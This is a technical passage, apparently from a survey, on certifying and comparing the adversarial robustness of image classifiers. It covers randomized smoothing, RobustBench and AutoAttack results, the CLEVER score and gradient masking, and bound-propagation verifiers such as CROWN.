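The certificate applies to the vote g, not to the original classifier f. Suppose f mislabels a tiny region next to a photograph of a red light. Random noise added to the photograph almost never lands in that region, so the vote stays at "red light" and g gets a large certified radius. An image from that region sent directly to f still gets the wrong label.

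One therefore has to use the vote for every prediction to benefit from the certificate. A prediction needs fewer samples than a certificate. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph from 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often make the procedure abstain by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied, even though the true majority label is still correct there.

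Most classifiers do badly on heavily noisy images, so smoothing an unchanged closed model usually gives poor accuracy. A denoiser placed in front of the model can fix this. The proof assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and the closed model together can serve as the base classifier. The user runs the denoiser locally and sends only cleaned images to the service. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, credit the idea to Salman and colleagues, who trained a denoiser for the purpose in 2020. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model instead, which is an image generator that works by removing noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the steps:

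1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and rescale it to match a noise level that the diffusion model knows.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
3. Send the result to the unchanged vision model and record its answer.

Carlini and colleagues remove the noise in a single step. If ε is the noise added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

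Errors in the estimate therefore matter more as σ grows. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance between original and cleaned images increased with σ in both L2 and LPIPS. The closed model then has to classify images unlike its training images, which can lower certified accuracy but doesn't invalidate a certificate.

The certificate also assumes that the model stays the same. If the provider replaces the model, the old certificates no longer apply, and an outsider may not notice the change. Some randomness in the service's answers is acceptable, because the theorem allows f to be random.

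### What a certificate costs

The standard certification procedure takes 100,100 queries per image. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Certifying a closed service on even 1,000 images would take about 100 million paid queries.

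Fewer queries are often enough. If f gives the same label on 95% of noisy copies and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.72 with 1,000 samples, 0.79 with 10,000 and 0.81 with 100,000. Using 100,000 samples matters mainly for large radii, because even if every sample gets the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only α^(1/n), by the calculation used above for failure rates. This limits the radius to about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000.

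A diffusion model adds to the computing time. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed DensePure, an earlier method that denoises in many steps and takes a majority vote, at 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues trained one network to serve as both the denoiser and the classifier. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy under L2 was on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii. It also needed 85 times less computation on average. Accuracy was still rising with model size and training effort when they stopped scaling up.

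Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the diffusion model and retrained the classifier. For each training image, they searched for the noise that most impaired the classifier's prediction after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. They claim the highest certified accuracy to date under L2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both methods require training the classifier, so someone who can only query a closed model cannot use them.

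*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each image. It treats denoising as a long series of noisy steps and uses a technique from data privacy to track how much an attacker could influence the final result. The paper reports that this can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet under L2.

The highest figures are for L1, which the dimension limit doesn't affect. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. Yang and colleagues' best figures at those radii in 2020 were 74% and 40%. The new method calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network, which requires more than query access to the network. Its figures are certificates in the usual sense only if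 the method accounts for the approximation error.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also give guarantees from samples. Suppose someone draws 999 random images from a perturbation set and records the model's margin on each. A new image drawn the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 margins. The chance that its margin is lower than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. If the lowest recorded margin is positive, the chance of a wrong answer on the new image is also at most 1 in 1,000.

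This figure is an average over all possible sets of 999 images. Getting 99.9% confidence for the particular set drawn requires the earlier formula, which gives a failure rate of at most 0.69%. Both figures apply only to random images.

Two related tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods alongside their usual proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's conformal method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

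*RRISE* uses the idea to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. It trains a second network to predict the vote, so a new image no longer needs thousands of noisy copies. A one-time conformal calibration then turns the predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. Such guarantees normally hold across images from the same source as the calibration images. They would offer weaker protection against someone who searches for images on which the second network overestimates robustness.

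### SobolBox

SobolBox, an entry by Sarthak Das in the same competition, treats the network as a black box. It tests points spread evenly over the permitted inputs, then searches around the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If any point violates the required property, SobolBox reports it as a counterexample. If none does, and the range of outputs it found is incompatible with a violation, it reports the property as proved.

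The true range may be wider than the range found, so Das calls these proofs "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the same warning for the previous year's version. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a similar tool, which returns "holds" on the same kind of evidence.

In 2026, SobolBox came 12th of 13 in the main track. It answered 559 instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses the network's weights. Part of the gap is because SobolBox entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. It answered 31% of the 1,794 instances in those benchmarks, while the winner answered 94% of all 3,373. SobolBox also can't handle networks with more than 21,201 inputs, which rules out 224-by-224 colour images.

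Of its 559 answers, 355 were counterexamples and 204 were claimed proofs. The organisers counted only two incorrect results, which is a good record for an unsound method. But a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so there could be more errors. Many of the instances had few inputs, such as 5 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 30 for the chatbot filters, and evenly spread samples cover such small spaces far better than the space of photographs.

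## Comparing the robustness of different architectures

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both depend on a radius, and the choice of radius can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A has a maximum safe radius of 5/255 on every test image, while model B has 3/255 on half of them and 12/255 on the rest. A scores 100% and B scores 50% at a radius of 4/255, but at 8/255 A falls to 0% while B stays at 50%.

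### Accuracy as a curve

A fuller comparison plots, for each radius, the share of images on which a model is both correct and robust. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when the radius is zero and never rises as the radius grows. The area under it is the average safe radius, if misclassified images are given a safe radius of zero. By this measure B is more robust, with 7.5/255 against 5/255.

B leads because it is robust at radii where some images may already show a different class. The comparison could therefore stop at a maximum radius c. For c between 5/255 and 12/255, A's area stays at 5/255 and B's is (3/255 + c)/2, so A wins if c is below 7/255 and B wins if it is above. A also wins if architectures are compared by the safe radius of their weakest image. All such summaries agree only when one curve is at least as high as the other at every radius. When the curves cross, the evaluator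 has to decide which radii matter.

As at a single radius, attacks and verifiers only bound the true curve from above and below.

### Coverage and the CLEVER score

Huang and colleagues called for metrics to compare architectures and pointed to early work on structural coverage, an idea from software testing. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Stricter versions, adapted from rules for aviation software, require tests that show how a neuron in one layer affects a neuron in the next.

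Coverage describes the tests more than the network. In the toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the single input (1, 0) activates all four hidden neurons, so one test gives 100% coverage but does not show how the network behaves on nearby inputs. A test generator that aims for high coverage may also find adversarial examples, but their number depends on the generator as well as the network.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the safe radius directly. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one wrong class. If g can fall by at most L per unit of distance, then the label can't change to that wrong class within a distance of

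min(g(x)/L, R),

where R is the radius of the ball in which L holds. With g(x) = 2 and L = 4, the safe radius is at least 0.5. L is the largest gradient of g anywhere in the ball, measured in L2 for an L2 radius and in L1 for an L∞ radius. Finding that maximum exactly is very hard for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Pick 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
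2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Compute min(g(x)/L, R), repeat for every other wrong class, and take the smallest result.

The third step uses extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave, so the estimate can exceed every gradient in the sample.

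The score can be computed without running an attack, even for ImageNet networks that verifiers of the time could not handle. But it did not establish which network was more robust. The table gives averages over 100 images, measured in L2, with a random wrong class as the attacker's target. The second column shows the size of the changes found by a strong attack.

| Network | CLEVER score | Change found by attack |
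|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |

The two columns rank the networks in opposite orders. The score was sometimes larger than a successful attack on the same image, which is impossible for a true lower bound. This happened on 23% of the images for Inception-v3 and on 2% for each of the other two networks.

### Hidden gradients

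A more basic objection came from Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Gradient masking, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes it, means that a network's gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. Goodfellow's example puts a rounding step in front of a fragile network:

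h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c.

With c = 255, the step rounds each pixel value to 8 bits, which hardly changes the network's behavior. But it makes the network a staircase function, flat everywhere except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER scores the network as highly robust, as it would a constant function.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples still miss them. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect by accident, and CLEVER does not detect it.

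*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who can see inside the network and work around the rounding step. Designers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the step as usual when computing the network's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient, because h(x) is close to x. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without any rounding, 0.102 with rounding to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated the score.

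The reply works for gradient masking that the designer knows about, but Goodfellow had already granted this case, and the reply doesn't answer his complaint about silent failures. A high score alone doesn't show whether an unfamiliar network is robust or its gradients are uninformative. This is a serious weakness in a tool for comparing architectures, because architectures may differ in how much they mask gradients.

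### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defence can easily and unintentionally choose an attack that is poorly suited to breaking it. AutoAttack reduces this problem by running four attacks with fixed settings. Some use gradients, but Square Attack only queries the model, so hidden gradients don't stop it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

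RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at fixed radii. It only accepts models that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation for each prediction. These rules exclude randomized smoothing and many defences based on diffusion models. The paper *RobustBench* also invites attacks designed for a particular model, so that new defences aren't simply tuned to AutoAttack.

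The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from April 2026, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The number of weights is estimated from each network's depth and width. RobustBench ranks models by the last column, which gives the lowest robust accuracy under any known attack.

| Architecture | Weights | Synthetic training images | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
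| The same with MeanSparse | 366 million | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.31% |

The model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the list, which has no entry newer than 2024. The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images is probably closer to 90% than 100%, judging by their estimate of human accuracy on such images.

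MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its activations from their average. It appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 1.5 percentage points, but an attack that used BPDA to bypass it removed the whole gain. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls the model with MeanSparse the most robust, based on the AutoAttack result. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation layer to a WideResNet-70-16, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% robust accuracy when attacked with adversarial examples made for the underlying network.

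In 2024, the MeanSparse paper reported raising the record accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, at a radius of 4/255. Both figures are for Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million weights. The correction on CIFAR-10 is a reason for some caution about the higher figure.

Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much robust training reduced a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related architecture because no figure for the exact one was available, but the 41 exact matches gave a similar gap of 7.9 points. This gap helps someone choosing an architecture distinguish the design's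 effect on accuracy from the loss caused by robust training.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. When transformers became competitive on ImageNet around 2020, several papers reported that they also withstood attacks better than convolutional networks.

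Those comparisons often used newer training methods for transformers than for convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained both with the same data, optimiser and ways of varying the training images. Convolutional networks then resisted attacks about as well as transformers. Transformers still did better on unattacked images that differed from the training data, such as drawings of familiar objects.

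*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared adversarially trained versions of standard vision transformers and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks redesigned along the lines of transformers. Robustness depended heavily on the training scheme and on the stem, the first few layers that turn pixels into features. The usual stem cuts the image into separate squares and processes each one in a single step. Replacing it with a short stack of overlapping convolutions made the networks more robust to the L∞ attacks used in training, and helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which training had not used.

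With these changes, ConvNeXts had the highest L∞ robustness at a given size, while transformers generalised best to the other norms. Which architecture is more robust therefore depends on the type of attack. The two families are also no longer clearly distinct, since one of the most useful changes to the transformer was adding some convolutions.

Someone who looked only at the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would reach a different conclusion. In April 2026, the best pure transformer, XCiT-L12, was in 44th place with 57.58%, behind dozens of convolutional networks. But its entry lists no synthetic images, and most of the top ten relied on tens or hundreds of millions of them. The ImageNet record, by contrast, belongs to a transformer. Neither ranking isolates the architecture, because entries differ in several other ways:

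- **Training data.** Entries that all use WideResNet-70-16 range from 57.14% to 70.69%, depending mostly on the data and training method. A PreActResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, reached 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images and so beat the weakest of these much larger networks.
- **Computation.** A model can have few weights and still need many operations per image, and training time varies separately from both. Singh and colleagues therefore plot robust accuracy against the number of weights and mark how many operations each network needs.
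- **Input size.** On a 224-by-224 colour image, an L∞ radius of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. At 384 by 384, it allows 10.4. Larger images show the network more detail but also give the attacker more to work with.
- **Attack strength.** The same attack may come closer to the worst case on one architecture than on another, as happened with MeanSparse.

Results on small images may also not carry over well to larger ones, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues. The paper's other objection is that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that simple detectors and human observers can spot them. That objection is about realism and needn't affect how two architectures compare.

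### The dimension of what a network recognises

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a property that one can measure without choosing an attack radius. For a class such as "cat", the paper considers the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%, whatever they look like to a person. The property is the number of independent directions in which this set varies.

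To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", until it passes 90%. They measure how much the resulting images vary in each of 3,072 independent directions. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j, the effective dimension is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

The dimension is 10 when the variance is split equally among ten directions, and close to 1 when one direction accounts for nearly all of it.

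For an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10 by the same formula, and about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. Nearly all of the images that this network classifies as cats with high confidence therefore look like noise to people. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a dimension above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

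Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. Some samples from the robust networks became recognisable, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, these classes were horses, dogs and deer, with dimensions between 80 and 140.

The experiment shows a correlation, but not that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, because none of the 18 networks was trained to lower it. The fixed threshold may also account for part of the correlation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so a threshold of 90% includes typical images for an ordinary network but only exceptional ones for a robust network.

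The explanation comes from a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − r)²,

where r is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term shrinks as d approaches D, because fewer directions remain in which the point can lie outside the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 at low dimensions to about 50 at full dimension.

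The derivation supports the direction of the effect but doesn't explain its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, but the largest L2 change within the usual attack radius is 1.74. In real networks, the distance from noise to the set did grow as the dimension fell, and distances from photographs followed a similar pattern.

Like CLEVER, the measure uses gradients for its sampling, so someone who can only query a network cannot use it. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation. All 18 networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison are convolutional, so the trend has not yet been tested between convolutional networks and transformers.

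### Why certified accuracy is not a neutral yardstick

A proof avoids the problem of weak attacks, but the share of images that can be proved robust depends on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al.) illustrates this with two MNIST networks that have the same architecture, two layers with 500 hidden neurons, but were trained differently. One was trained using a bound based on linear programming, and the other using a bound based on semidefinite programming, which can also express constraints on products of neuron values.

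The table shows the results at an L∞ radius of 0.1 for one verifier of each type. Both verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove a true property.

| | Trained with linear bound | Trained with semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by linear verifier | 82% | 42% |
| Proved by semidefinite verifier | 88% | 88% |
| Withstood an attack | 88% | 90% |

The true share is 88% for the first network and between 88% and 90% for the second, but the first appears almost twice as robust when measured by the linear verifier. This 40-point gap arose because the linear verifier's bounds are tight on the first network, which was trained to make them tight, and loose on the second. The semidefinite verifier does well on both networks but takes about 329 minutes per image.

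As a remedy, Maleki and colleagues propose running several verifiers from fastest to slowest and stopping as soon as one succeeds. Every verifier is sound, so one proof is enough, and the cascade certifies every image that any of its verifiers can certify. On the first network, 18% of the images go on to the semidefinite verifier, and the average time is 59 minutes. On the second, 58% do, and the average time falls to 191 minutes.

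A cascade can also certify more images than its strongest verifier. In another of their experiments, the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of the images and the cascade certified 36%, because the semidefinite verifier often failed to reach a solution on images that the less computationally demanding verifier could handle.

This makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on which verifiers are used. At a radius of 0.1, the cascade certifies 88% of images for both networks. At 0.2, a faster version certifies 82% for the network trained with the linear bound and 68% for the other, and at 0.25 it certifies 78% and 36%. The second network may be less robust at large radii, or both verifiers may be too loose there to prove its robustness. Only attacks at the same radii can help distinguish these explanations. The experiments also cover only small networks on MNIST, and on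 larger networks a verifier's time limit can affect the comparison.

Reporting both bounds for each network shows how much a comparison has established. One network is provably more robust than another on a test set only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's robust accuracy under attack. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model trained for verification, a 5-layer convolutional network. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The leading model, WideResNet-94-16, scores 73.71% under attack but has no certified accuracy in the list, so it is very probably more robust than the convolutional network, but nobody has proved this.

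## Bounding a network's output

Finding the exact minimum margin over a perturbation set takes too long for most networks, so verifiers usually compute a lower bound on it, which proves robustness if it is positive.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A network with two inputs is enough to compare the methods. Both inputs lie within ε of 0, so the perturbation set is an L∞ ball, which here is a square. The margin is

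margin = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each ReLU is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, which gives four cases with a linear formula for each:

- both on: 2.5 − 2x₁
- only the first on: 2.5 − x₁ − x₂
- only the second on: 2.5 − x₁ + x₂
- both off: 2.5

In each of the first three cases the margin can fall to 2.5 − 2ε, and in the fourth it stays at 2.5. The smallest margin is therefore 2.5 − 2ε, so the maximum safe radius is 1.25.

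A neuron is called unstable if it is on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. No known method always avoids this growth. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a fast method that always finds one if it exists could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

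Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why it is hard to bound a network's output exactly. Suppose the puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the goal is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 per variable. For the example clause, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), with s = a + b + (1 − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. To rule out values in between, the network also computes ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) for each variable, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms, and it can reach m + n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m + n/2 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

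This result is about the worst case, and some networks are much easier to verify than others. Salman, Yang and colleagues note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, can take several hours to find the safe radius of one input on a network with 300 neurons. Another exact method, by Tjeng and colleagues, handled medium-sized networks, but it was fast only on networks trained in a way that makes verification easier.

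### Three bounds for the small network

Intervals give the lower bound that takes the least computation. If the inputs to a layer have centre c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. In the small network, both sums lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU is at most 2ε and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε. This certifies a radius of 0.625, half the true value.

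Interval bounds are loose here because they do not account for the two neurons sharing inputs. The first ReLU reaches 2ε only when x₂ = ε and the second only when x₂ = −ε, so they cannot both reach 2ε at once.

A straight line above each ReLU retains part of this connection. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, it is z/2 + ε. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

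ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the certified radius rises to 0.833.

The third bound adds a constraint on both neurons together. In all four cases, the two ReLU outputs add up to at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2ε, and this bound is exact.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
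| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| One upper line per neuron | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Joint constraint | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The network is robust at ε = 1, but only the joint constraint proves it. Finding that constraint required checking all four cases, so it saved no work on a network this small. On a larger network, one can derive a joint constraint for a few neurons and constrain the rest individually.

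### CROWN and α-CROWN

Huan Zhang and colleagues published CROWN in 2018. It extends the calculation with straight lines to networks of any depth by working backwards from the output. It also needs a line below each unstable ReLU, for which any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Suppose the margin is at least aᵀy + c, where y holds the outputs of some layer of ReLUs and z their weighted sums. One step backwards works as follows:

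1. If a neuron's coefficient aᵢ is positive, replace yᵢ with its lower line αᵢzᵢ.
2. If aᵢ is negative, replace yᵢ with its upper line uᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).
3. If the neuron is stable, replace yᵢ with zᵢ (always on) or 0 (always off).
4. Collect the terms into gᵀz + h, then add the c from before to h.
5. Substitute z = Wx + b, where x is the output of the previous layer. The new coefficients are Wᵀg and the new constant is h + gᵀb.

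When the steps reach the input, the bound is a single linear function aᵀx + c. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x̂ has a simple formula:

- L∞ ball: aᵀx̂ + c − ε‖a‖₁
- L2 ball: aᵀx̂ + c − ε‖a‖₂

In the small network, both ReLUs have coefficient −1, so CROWN uses the two upper lines. This gives the function 2.5 − 2ε − x₁, whose minimum is the bound 2.5 − 3ε found above.

The upper lines require l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes them layer by layer, with a backward pass for each neuron, and these passes account for most of the computation. In a network with L layers of n neurons, computing interval bounds takes about 2Ln² multiplications, while CROWN can take about L²n³. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, interval bounds take about 10 million multiplications and CROWN takes up to roughly 25 billion, which a modern graphics card can still do in a fraction of a second.

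Computing time matters more when a verifier needs many bounds, for instance because it has split a problem into cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all the bounds inside the network can take 10 seconds per case, while keeping the old linear functions and only evaluating them on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

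The slopes α make no difference to the small network's lowest margin, because only the upper lines enter that calculation. They do affect its highest margin, which a verifier would need if the margin fed into another layer. Replacing each ReLU with its lower line gives

margin ≤ 2.5 − α₁(x₁ + x₂) − α₂(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.5 + 2ε · max(α₁, α₂).

At ε = 1, lower lines with a slope of one half give an upper bound of 3.5. These lines are parallel to the upper ones, as in the earlier method Fast-Lin. Lower lines with a slope of zero give a bound of 2.5, which is the true maximum. CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed rule based on each neuron's range.

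In 2021, Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes for the bound at hand. It computes

max over α of (min over x of g(α)ᵀx + h(α)),

where g(α)ᵀx + h(α) is the linear function that the backward pass produces with slopes α. After each pass, the program changes the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound and resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time. The cost is that of CROWN multiplied by the number of steps.

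### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The upper line, together with the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, encloses the graph of a ReLU in a triangle. Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017. No smaller convex set contains the graph, so a method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set, using only the range of its weighted sum, can't give tighter bounds than the triangles do.

For the small network at ε = 1, the input (1, 0) makes both weighted sums 1, so both ReLUs return 1. But the triangles allow each to return 1.5, which puts the margin at −0.5. CROWN already gives this bound, and tuning or a better solver can't improve it.

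Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to a large group of verifiers, including CROWN. It also applies to verifiers, such as Wong and Kolter's, that solve a dual problem, maximising a lower bound instead of minimising the margin.

To find out how much the limit matters, the team computed the best possible triangle bounds by solving linear programs for every neuron in the network. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows certified accuracy (in per cent) on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour per problem, and the last column is an upper limit from the adversarial examples the solver found.

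| Training | L∞ radius | Fast method | Best triangle bounds | Exact solver | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best triangle bounds certify about 10 percentage points more images than the fast method, and the exact solver certifies another 27 points. The network is robust on the images that only the exact solver certifies, but no triangle method can prove it. The gap nearly disappears for the network trained with the bounds.

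The safe radii show a similar pattern. On ten MNIST images, for networks trained in the first two ways, the radii certified with triangle bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the gap can grow with depth because loose bounds in early layers widen the triangles in later ones.

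*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still treating neurons one at a time. It relaxes each ReLU as a function of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum alone. In the small network, x₁ is at most ε, so the first ReLU is at most x₂ + ε and the second is at most ε − x₂. Their sum is therefore at most 2ε, which is the exact bound. In the paper's tests, a fast version of the method, which propagates bounds like CROWN, certified more inputs than the best triangle bounds could.

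### Joint constraints on several neurons

A joint constraint limits a combination of several neurons' values, as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε does for the small network. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so verifiers have to choose which ones to constrain.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select only two or three neurons from a single layer. To choose them, they adapt a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. It scores each unstable neuron by an estimate of how widely the output could still range with that neuron fixed on or off. For the selected neurons, the method builds constraints of the form

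Σₖ sₖ(yₖ − wₖzₖ) ≤ t,

where wₖ is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line, and each sₖ is −1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them not zero. With d neurons there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 ways to choose the signs: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find t, the method bounds the left side separately for every combination of on and off and keeps the loosest result.

They added this to Marabou, a verifier that splits the problem into cases if the first bounds are not enough to decide it. They tested it on six fully connected MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, using L∞ radii from 0.02 to 0.08. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved, either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample, with a limit of 235 minutes per query.

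| Network | Queries | Usual bounds | Joint constraints on selected neurons | Joint constraints on nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
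| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |
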